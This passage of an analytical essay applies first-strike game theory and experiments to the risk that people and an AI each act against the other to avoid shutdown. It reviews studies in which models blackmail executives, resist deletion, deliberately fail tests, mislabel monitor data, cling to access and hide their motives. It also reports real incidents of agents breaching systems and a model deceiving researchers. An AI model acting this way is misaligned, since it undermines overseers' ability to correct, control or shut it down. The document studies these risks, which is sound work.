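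Another possibility is that leaders understood the danger and took care to avoid it. Silos, submarines and the fail-safe procedure would then explain why the record is so peaceful. This reading also fits Gavin's point that reconnaissance satellites, which arrived just as Schelling and others were writing about surprise attack, made it much harder to prepare a massive attack in secret. But almost any evidence would fit this explanation, because a war would have confirmed the theory and the absence of war is taken to confirm that people listened to it.

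The world may also have been lucky. If the chance of a preemptive nuclear strike had been 2% every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, there would still have been about a 21% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 10% a year, the chance would have been about one in 3,000. The record is therefore good evidence that vulnerable forces don't make war likely in any given year, but weak evidence against an annual risk of 1% or 2%, which would still be far too high.

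A fourth explanation depends on how much retaliation it takes to deter an attack. Gavin notes that some strategists thought a few surviving nuclear weapons were enough, and Kaysen's plan would have left the Soviet Union with a few. Schelling's condition predicts restraint in that case, because striking first would be nearly as bad as being struck. An attack could have destroyed most of the forces of 1961, but the theory predicts instability only if an attack would leave the victim unable to do unacceptable harm, which is very hard to do when the victim has nuclear weapons. An AI that had disabled all but one of the engineers' off-switches might have much less to fear from the last one than a country would from a few surviving nuclear weapons.

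This explanation and the one about careful leaders seem to account for more of the record than the claim that military vulnerability doesn't matter. Israel's generals in 1967 and the American officials who planned the bomber alert clearly worried about losing their forces on the ground. But other considerations, such as the loss of allies, usually outweighed this fear.

### First-strike games

An experiment, unlike history, can show what people do when the threat is removed. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, gave two strangers 1,500 yen each and a red button on a computer screen. For 60 seconds, either player could pay 100 yen to destroy 1,000 yen of the other's money and disable the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept everything. About half of the players pressed. In another version, only one player in each pair had a button and so faced no threat,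 and one person out of 26 used it.

Greed can't explain the results, because a player who attacks in this game always ends up with less than a player who is left alone. Spite can't explain them either, because a spiteful player would also have been willing to attack someone who had no button. The main difference between the two versions is that the other player could attack first in one of them.

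Players' behaviour suggests that it was reasonable to expect the other player to want to attack, although Simunovic writes the opposite in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis about these experiments. About half of the players pressed the button, almost all of them within the first second. If each player is equally likely to be the faster when both attack, then by Schelling's condition pressing is the better choice when the other player is more than about 18% likely to press. With about half pressing, a player who pressed could expect to keep 1,175 yen and a player who waited only 1,000. Attacking was a sensible response to how people played, although they played that way largely because they were afraid of each other.

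*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with 176 Japanese students and lower stakes. Each started with 1,000 yen and would lose 500 if attacked, while attacking still cost 100. These payoffs raise the threshold to one-third. Only 19% of the players attacked, so waiting was the better choice on average. Men attacked much more often than women, 30% against 5%. The players were also grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, and they attacked members of the other group exactly as often as members of their own.

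In a Chinese version of the experiment, Liu, Song and Li (2022), in *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, found that 57% of players attacked when both had a button, and 32% when only one did. Threat still made a large difference, but nearly a third of players attacked someone who could not attack them. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they described pressing the button as a way to stop the other player from causing a loss, which makes little sense if the other player has no button.

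| Experiment | Chance of attack that justifies attacking | Attacked when both could | Attacked when only one could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues | 18% | about 50% | 4% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 33% | 19% | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 10% | 57% | 32% |

The thresholds in the table come from applying Schelling's condition to each game's payoffs. People attacked most often where the threshold was lowest and least often where it was highest. The theory predicts this pattern, but three experiments in two countries are too few to establish it.

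Liu and colleagues then offered the players a milder option, a blue button that cost both players 10 coins out of 150 and prevented any further attack. When both players were armed, 46% chose the blue button and only 13% still attacked with the red button. Most of the people who had attacked before seem to have wanted safety and to have been willing to get it without doing much harm.

The role of emotion is less clear. Players who had attacked reported more fear, but they reported it after choosing and may have been justifying their choice. Earlier experiments that Liu and colleagues discuss found that hope reduced attacks and that fear had no such clear effect. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) describes a version played between groups, in which a threat made people more afraid and more hopeful but did not change how often they struck. This last result makes it harder to extend the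 findings to governments or companies, since those decide in groups.

#### When one player gets ahead

Most real rivals meet more than once, and Abbink and de Haan (2014) studied repeated encounters in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*. Pairs of players earned money over many rounds, and either player could wipe out the other's earnings and permanently disarm them. The study found no sign that players attacked out of pure nastiness, but they strongly feared that their opponent would. Trust made attacks much rarer. According to the later paper by Abbink and colleagues, up to 80% of the players in that experiment attacked.

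The later experiment added an arms race. In each of 12 rounds, players could pay one Australian dollar for a "rocket" and a dollar and a half to strike. A strike destroyed the player with fewer rockets. If both had the same number, it destroyed both, much as a nuclear attack would if each side had a secure second strike. The instructions avoided military language and called the rockets tokens.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck |
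|---|---|
| Both start equal and see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Both start equal but rockets are hidden | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the players can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

In the first version, nobody struck while the two sides were equal. In 12 pairs, the players matched each other rocket for rocket to the end, which was wasteful but kept the peace. In the other 17, one player got ahead at some point, and in 13 of those the leader struck, usually at once. When players couldn't see each other's rockets, one got ahead in 16 pairs without knowing it, and all 16 stayed at peace. Players had good reason not to strike when their opponent might be equally armed.

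The size of the lead mattered too. Of the 21 strikes in the version with an unequal start, 15 came when the players were only half a rocket apart. Most of the pairs that stayed at peace kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. Waiting was riskier for a player with a narrow lead than for one with a wide lead, because a narrow lead could disappear in the next round. The engineers are in a similar position to the players with a narrow lead, because their advantage may not last either.

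Trade reduced strikes from 70% of pairs to 27%. In each round, the players could split seven dollars if they agreed on how to divide it, which they nearly always did, and a strike ended this income. This gives some support to Salib and Goldstein's idea that trade could keep people and AIs at peace, although two students splitting a fixed sum have an easier bargain to reach than people and AIs would.

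*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment on the related problem of a shift in power. In the game, a rising player makes an offer to a declining player, who can accept or fight. The odds then move in the rising player's favour before a second offer. The declining player fought less often when the shift was smaller, when the rising player could commit to a later offer, and when the two could communicate. The first two findings match what Fearon and Powell derived. The third is more surprising, because nothing obliges a player to keep a promise made in conversation.

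In all of these experiments, the players were mostly students, and the most they could lose was a modest sum of money. They had no generals, voters or allies. Real leaders would have far more reason to hesitate before a nuclear attack, so the attack rates are a poor guide to how often governments would strike. But the experiments do show that the other side's ability to strike first can by itself lead many peaceful people to attack.

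### Leaders who might lose control of their weapons

War games put people in a more realistic crisis, with advisers, maps and several hours to argue. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes one played by 580 people in 115 teams at universities, military colleges and a weapons laboratory. More than half of the players had at least 15 years of professional experience. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region. In a second, more dangerous crisis, the neighbour invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

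The teams received different information about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, the networks through which leaders order a launch. Some learned that the enemy had a cyberattack that would probably cut off their ability to launch. Others learned that they could do this to the enemy. A third group had both the cyberattack and the vulnerability, and a fourth had neither. Teams with only the vulnerability were in the position that should produce use-it-or-lose-it pressure.

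| What the team had | Raised nuclear alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| A cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| A cyber weapon and a weakness | 38% | 11% |
| A weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams that had only a weakness used nuclear weapons, even with an invasion under way, and fear of the weakness did not appear in any written plan as a reason to use them. In the surveys, 60% of players on these teams in the first crisis and 48% in the second said the weakness had made them more cautious about nuclear use. Some explained that they doubted whether their weapons would still work.

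Schneider and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the weakness led to restraint. The teams' answers support this better than their actions do. Teams with neither a weakness nor a cyber weapon didn't use nuclear weapons either, so the actions can't show that the weakness reduced nuclear use. The clearest result is that the weakness didn't cause nuclear use. The differences in nuclear use between groups also rest on few cases, since the 21% of one group that used nuclear weapons is only about half a dozen teams.

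One of the exposed teams planned to let lower-level commanders retaliate on their own after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell the enemy so. Others planned to make the response automatic. Eisenhower and the designers of Perimeter had reacted in much the same way. Schneider and colleagues don't report how many teams made such plans, but they regard this as one of the main dangers the game revealed, because it makes an accidental launch more likely.

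The cyber weapon had a much stronger effect than the weakness. In the first crisis, 45% of the teams that had only the weapon used it. In the second, 82% of them did, as did 92% of the teams that had both the weapon and the weakness. Almost a third of the teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Many teams combined it with air strikes or commando raids on the enemy's nuclear forces. Teams received the same warnings about uncertainty for both the weapon and the weakness, but they tended to trust the weapon.

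Something like use-it-or-lose-it pressure appeared in teams' decisions about cyberattacks. Teams learned from their briefing that nobody knew how long their access to the enemy's system would last. Players also thought a cyberattack was covert and less provocative than bombing. One team that had the cyberweapon and was also vulnerable to attack wrote that it had to assume its own system was compromised, and would attack the enemy's to buy time. Its vulnerability led it to strike first, but with a milder weapon. The game can't show how much the uncertainty about access mattered, because every team with the cyberweapon faced it, and some preferred to save the weapon for later.

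The teams played against a written scenario, not each other, so nobody saw how their plans would have interacted. A team that launched a quiet cyberattack, believing it was safe, could have been attacking the team whose commanders had orders to answer such an attack with nuclear weapons.

### An opponent that isn't human

People in all three settings were more willing to strike when they thought they could disarm the other side than when they were merely exposed. Israel attacked an air force it could destroy on the ground, while Egypt, equally exposed but less sure of its position, waited. Players with more rockets struck, and so did teams with a cyber weapon. This suggests that a company is most likely to act while its off-switch still seems to work. Engineers who thought they had a 90% chance of shutting the AI down, and were about to lose that chance, would resemble the player who is half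 a rocket ahead. Once they doubted the switch, they might do nothing, like the teams that feared their weapons were already useless.

Kennedy's restraint in 1961 is the main exception, and the reason for it may not apply to an AI. An attack would have risked millions of American lives. The players in the war game also dreaded using nuclear weapons, which one team described as "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first". Nasser and Meir held back for fear of provoking the United States or losing its support. Nobody is likely to treat a company as an aggressor for switching off its own software, so an early shutdown is more like the red button or the cyberattack than a nuclear launch. The loss of business would hold the company back, but none of these games included that.

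People also judged their opponents by themselves. A student with a red button can guess that the student in the next room is nervous, because anyone would be. The engineers can't assume the same about an AI. They might overestimate its fear and attack needlessly, or fail to see that it had calculated its chances and was about to act. The experiment with Klee and Kandinsky is little help here, because two people with different tastes in paintings still have almost everything else in common.

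*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, comes a little closer to a confrontation between humans and an AI. In early 2023, CSIS ran crisis games with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security, and varied what they knew about a rival power's use of AI. What the players knew made no observable difference to their strategy. But the rival was still a human government with cities to lose, and the AI was one of its tools.

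This evidence covers only the human side of the crisis. The players attacked out of fear, or held back out of hope, squeamishness or a desire to keep their income from trade. An AI might have none of these motives, or might have learned to imitate them from human writing.

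## How AI models behave when threatened with shutdown

In theory, an AI that expects a shutdown at the next step should accept far worse odds than one that expects to keep running. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by telling language models, in simulated workplaces, that someone is about to delete or replace them. Some models react to the threat, but there is much less evidence that they act sooner or more harshly because time is running out.

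### Threats of replacement

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers as email assistants at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, that the company's new strategy conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

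Lynch and colleagues then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals separately. Most models still resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement without any conflict, in some cases even when the new model would share their goals. A conflict of goals alone was enough to make models leak confidential documents. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a conflict.

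This comparison shows that a threat of replacement affects how models behave. It doesn't show whether the time left before replacement also matters, because every threatened model had only until the afternoon and the others faced no threat. A model with a year left might have blackmailed the executive just as often, or it might have waited.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, points out that the scenario made harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal. A model that used blackmail may just have been solving the immediate problem. The review also notes that the study covered only acute crises and did not test whether a model would take preventive action over a longer period.

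Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test in which models answered a series of questions. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next question would trigger a shutdown script. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Some models resisted, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that most of the results for twelve of the models may be evidence against widespread resistance. Telling a model that it would never run again modestly increased resistance, but only in models that already resisted.

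Other studies have produced mixed evidence on how much such threats matter. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which removing a threat of deletion almost eliminated scheming by one model under one prompt. It cites another in which a notice of permanent termination had no clear effect on how often agents broke rules to take a shortcut. The two studies used different models, settings and measures of misbehaviour, so it is hard to tell why their results differ.

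Zhang and colleagues changed one condition at a time in the same scenarios. In each scenario, a simulated person leaves a decision about an AI agent to the agent itself, then stays silent. In one, a hospital pharmacy's agent must report faults in its own dose checks, and the information it has shows that the report will get it shut down. The researchers defined self-preservation as any behaviour that prevented, delayed or reversed an agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason for the behaviour. Across 15 models and almost 7,000 runs, agents did this 26% of the time. In 70% of those cases, the person didn't get the outcome they needed.

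Agents resisted less often when the threat was less severe. In a core set of 12 scenarios, they blocked permanent deletion in 24% of runs, but blocked a restricted mode that left their data and settings intact in 12%. The theory predicts this direction, because an AI that keeps something after submitting has more to lose by resisting. But the agents had to decide immediately in both versions, so this comparison also tests the effect of the size of the loss, not the time left.

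An AI that strikes first must do something nobody asked it to do. In the core scenarios, an agent could block the outcome just by stalling. Zhang and colleagues also tried versions in which the shutdown or restriction would happen automatically unless the agent intervened. In these versions, agents showed self-preservation slightly more often than in the core scenarios (35% of runs versus 30%), but most of those that did only objected, and agents blocked the outcome less often (16% versus 24%).

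Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when people asked them to give up access or computing power. Their rate of resistance to shutdown requests was near the middle of the range. The resistance to giving up access is a bad sign for the engineers in the opening example, whose trouble began with access rights they could no longer cancel. An AI that accepts shutdown but refuses to give up its access can still reduce people's ability to shut it down later.

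### Whether newer models resist less

*Agentic Misalignment* reports a 96% blackmail rate for two models in a scenario designed to provoke blackmail. The 26% rate in *SurvAIval* covers 15 models in 142 scenarios and includes much milder behaviour, so the lower figure doesn't show that resistance has fallen.

Comparing models within *SurvAIval* is more useful, and it shows that newer models did not always show less self-preservation. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 64% of runs and the newer Gemini 4 Argon in only 4%, but Claude Haiku 5.5 showed it in 61%, well above the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Two recent and more capable models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had some of the lowest rates. When they did resist, they argued or stalled, and neither acted covertly or intervened to stop the shutdown. This is encouraging, although nobody has tested them in the scenario in which Claude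 Opus 4 often chose blackmail.

### Nuclear crises with and without a deadline

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to testing time pressure. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack.

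In 95% of the games, at least one player reached or passed the level of a limited nuclear strike. This count includes some threats against cities, which Payne ranks above a limited strike. Human teams in the war game by Schneider and colleagues used nuclear weapons much less often, though they faced two crises rather than a long series of moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, although they were available on every turn and Powell thought concessions could stabilize many crises.

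Nine games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side that held more territory at the deadline won. The table gives each model's average action on Payne's scale, where a full conventional offensive scores 80, the first nuclear warning scores 125, and a limited nuclear strike scores 450.

| Model | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
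|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0% | 75% |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It reached the level of a nuclear strike in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It often held back until late in the game. In a race for mineral rights, it was behind on the final turn, wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", used a nuclear weapon and won. An AI that knew the date of its own replacement would have a similar reason to work normally until the last step and then try to prevent the replacement.

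GPT-5.2's earlier restraint misled its opponents. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to victory and thought GPT-5.2 might be losing its resolve, because GPT-5.2 had made a nuclear threat and not followed through. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. People who judge an AI by months of good behaviour could make the same mistake if it is running out of time to act.

However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, some of which also had higher stakes, such as the overthrow of the player's government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of higher stakes. The rules also rewarded aggression by giving territory to the side that took the more extreme action on a turn.

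One scenario was about use-it-or-lose-it pressure. Each player was told in its prompt that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that hesitation meant annihilation. These instructions came close to recommending a first strike, but the models reacted differently from one another. Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2. In a game against Gemini, Claude doubted its intelligence reports and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. Gemini backed off in response, and Claude then gradually escalated and won. Fearon's gunslingers fear this outcome, in which a player loses because it responded to its opponent's restraint.

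Payne reports that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in this scenario in earlier rounds, when the game didn't enforce the deadline. This is the closest the study comes to changing only the deadline, but Payne doesn't say how many of those rounds there were. The models were also reacting mostly to the prompt's description of vulnerability, because their weapons were much safer under the game's rules than the prompt suggested. Each turn of all-out nuclear war destroyed about 18% of a side's nuclear forces, before an adjustment for relative strength.

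Later studies have asked models about nuclear crises without repeating Payne's games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to advise a country in one-off scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8% to 23% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a strike most often, but only 1.9% of the time.

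Payne's players had many chances to escalate, which explains part of the difference. A player with an independent 1.9% chance of striking on each turn would strike at least once in about 26% of 16-turn games. But Claude struck at least once in 86% of Payne's games, and Gemini in 79%. Rules that rewarded escalation, or an opponent who kept escalating, may explain much of the remaining difference.

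Jensen and colleagues also added sentences to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was in danger and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear options more often. Since the added text both raised the stakes and suggested a strike, the result doesn't show which of these mattered. The models gave the same answer in all five runs of a crisis question only 43% of the time, so a tournament of 21 games might turn out quite differently if someone ran it again.

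### Self-preservation, the task or a role

A model that resists shutdown might be trying to preserve itself or finish its work, or it might be acting out a familiar story about an AI that fights back. Use-it-or-lose-it instability can arise without a survival instinct, because an AI that cares only about its task also loses something when people switch it off. But the reason a model resists affects what would make it act early. For example, an AI that wants to finish a job has no reason to act early if the job will be done before the shutdown.

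Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish these motives with pairs of scenarios in which the agent made the same decision but the harm fell on someone or something else.

| The agent's task | Version A | Version B | Self-preservation in A | Self-preservation in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | The detector will monitor the agent | It will monitor a person or another AI | 21% | 7% |
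| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to the agent's deletion | The score changes nothing | 24% | 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of its notes | It holds no such notes | 54% | 10% |
| Choose which services survive a budget cut | The rule would remove an ordinary tool | The rule would remove the agent | 64% | 51% |

Agents mislabelled transcripts and deliberately failed the knowledge test more often when the consequences would fall on them, which is good evidence of self-preservation. But they were also much more likely to resist deletion when a clinic would lose its notes, and they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. The difference in the budget scenario may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the agents put themselves first.

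The reasons agents gave also responded to different changes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced deletion with restriction, the share of runs in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When the work could go on without the agent, agents cited the task about half as often, but cited their own fate as often as before. Both motives therefore seem to be present, in different models or at different times.

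An agent's stated reasons are not always its real ones. The model gpt-oss-120b showed self-preservation in 79 runs with readable reasoning. In 35 of these, the model reasoned mainly about its own survival, but it told the person so in only 17.

Role-play is harder to test. Qwen3.8-27B kept referring to its assigned goal and planned to hide its actions, which Zhang and colleagues think looks more like role-play than self-preservation. But agents blocked the outcome less often when the scenario exaggerated its consequences into a disaster. One might expect the opposite if they were playing along with a dramatic story, though an exaggerated scenario may also be easier to recognize as a test. In nuclear scenarios, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. If a model had a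 settled view of the costs and benefits, the language should make little difference.

An experiment could separate these explanations by independently varying how long an AI has left and how likely its resistance is to succeed, but none of these tests did so. An AI that calculated as the theory assumes would resist a shutdown due tomorrow even with a 10% chance of success, but would resist one due next year only if its odds were good. The behavior of an AI that cared about its task would depend on whether it could finish in time. An AI that was playing a role might resist at any odds, as long as the story seemed to call for resistance.

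### When models suspect a test

Many models recognize these scenarios as tests. In the *SurvAIval* runs for which Zhang and colleagues had the models' reasoning, Kimi K3 wrote that it was probably in a test in 95% of runs, and Qwen3.8-27B did so in 98%. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety audits and found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. But the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

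A model that suspects it is being tested might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs when it wrote that it believed the scenario was genuine, but in only 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that tests may underestimate how often models would misbehave in real use. But the experiment didn't control what the model believed, and whatever made it think a situation was real may also have made blackmail seem more useful.

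When Zhang and colleagues told agents directly that they were being evaluated, the effect was much smaller, with self-preservation falling only from 68% to 60%. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B also resisted in 29% and 48% of their runs, respectively, although they thought almost all of the runs were tests.

A model can also be wrong about what is real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The incident did not involve shutdown, but it is a good reason not to dismiss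 bad behaviour just because a model thought it was in a test.

It may become harder to find out why a model behaves as it does. Researchers rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down to tell whether it resisted shutdown to save itself or to finish its work. Monitors also rely partly on this reasoning to catch misbehaving AIs, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let them do so are weakening.

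GPT-5.2's nuclear strikes in Payne's games are weak evidence of what it would do to prevent its own deletion, because the models were playing invented leaders and GPT-5.2 would go on running whichever country won. The strikes show which actions it favors for a leader who is short of time, which matters if governments ask it for advice.

### The missing human opponent

In *Agentic Misalignment* and *SurvAIval*, the AI has already discovered the plan or decision that threatens it. Use-it-or-lose-it instability can begin earlier, when the AI only suspects that people are becoming afraid of it. None of the models in these tests had to judge how nervous its operators were, or whether acting against them would confirm their fears. After handing over the decision, the simulated person in *SurvAIval* can't react to anything the agent does.

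People's ability to shut the AI down doesn't decline over time in any of these tests, and no human player has to choose between acting now and waiting for better evidence. Payne's games have two sides that react to each other, but both sides are AIs.

The results could still affect what people do by changing how dangerous they think an AI is. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed self-preservation in 61% and 64% of runs. But Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly stalled, often by handing the decision back to the person, and intervened to stop the outcome in only about 2% of all its runs, compared with about 29% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The engineers in the opening example should act if they think there is more than about an 11% chance that their AI is hostile. If they looked only at the overall rates, they might conclude that both models were far above that threshold and shut down one that was far more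 likely to stall than to act against them.

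## How fast people have halted or withdrawn AI systems

The engineers in the opening example could mistakenly shut down a harmless AI, or they could investigate for so long that they could no longer shut down a hostile one. In 2026, companies and the US government decided several times to halt real AI systems, and there are signs of both mistakes in those decisions.

| Decision | What prompted it | How long it took | What stopped |
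|---|---|---|---|
| The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | About a day after a cabinet member heard of it | Both models, for nearly everyone until July 1 |
| OpenAI takes an internal service offline, July 4 | AI agents had broken into it | A week after a monitoring tool flagged them | Tests, for three days |
| OpenAI pauses training of new models, summer | The same agents had broken into another company | Unclear, but the company learned of it a week late | Training, for two weeks |
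| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | Bad behaviour in internal tests | Before release | The launch planned for October |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November 30 | No particular incident | Not applicable | One large training run, for at least six weeks |

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, has filters that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organizations.

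*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the withdrawal to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who found a way around Fable 5's filters and reported it to Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to the treasury secretary. The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes. A letter imposing export controls arrived shortly after 5 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

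The controls applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. But the company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

The government may well have overreacted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one software flaw, and that every other model the company tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the withdrawal removed very little danger, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government disagreed. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks,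 the former White House AI czar, as saying that the flaw made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure doesn't explain the government's hurry. The models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled or rented, and the government could have sent the same letter a week later with the same effect. Under the human timing condition, the only risk of investigating first was the damage hackers might have done with Fable 5 in the meantime.

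Politics may explain more. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models, and the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and that the defense secretary publicly celebrated the controls. According to a press report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had widened access to an earlier Mythos model. However, Fortune (2026) reported that officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, and included a denial that the Pentagon dispute was involved. The case is therefore better evidence of how quickly a government can act against a company it already distrusts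 than of how quickly one would react to an unfamiliar danger.

The withdrawal was less disruptive because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available. But it came as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it alarmed buyers abroad. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to be warier of American AI if Washington could switch it off.

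Some American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. DW reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively.

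In the theory, a higher shutdown rate gives an AI more reason to confront people. People took Fable 5 offline after three days because of what its users might do and, perhaps, because of its maker's disputes. An AI that cared about staying in use couldn't have prevented this by behaving well, and it couldn't easily predict the next case. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has since adopted a framework for AI models without publishing it, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. However, Anthropic did not delete the models when it lost the right to offer them, so the threat is milder than it looks.

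### OpenAI's agents and a cancelled launch

OpenAI made the opposite mistake two weeks later. During a test of its models' abilities, a group of AI agents got into one of the company's internal software services. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged their activity on June 27 but the test was allowed to continue. By July 4 the agents had a permanent account on the service. OpenAI took the service offline only when it failed that day, and resumed testing on July 7.

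The agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers. OpenAI didn't connect the breach with its own test until it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

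This is the closest real case to the opening example. The agents had gained access nobody had granted them, and they could have used it to make themselves harder to stop. But OpenAI found they were looking for answers to their test questions. They are not known to have tried to avoid a shutdown, and the service went offline when OpenAI turned it off. So people can lose some control over an AI that isn't trying to escape, and can take a week to respond even after an alarm has worked.

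OpenAI later responded more strongly. According to Fortune (2026), it paused the training of new models for two weeks, added monitoring, isolated its test environments more strictly and delayed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic insisted its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. But Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that summer that their models had also hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares, which gave each a reason to avoid a scandal and a reason not to fall behind. Outsiders can't easily tell which mattered more.

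In September OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. The company confirmed that the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that in internal tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks (summarized in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

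Cancelling the launch looks like good judgement, but it was also fairly easy, because no customer had the model yet and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Cancelling a launch also protects less than it seems to against the danger in the theory, because a company can keep running an unreleased model on its own computers, where an AI that wanted to prevent its own shutdown would have the best chance of doing so.

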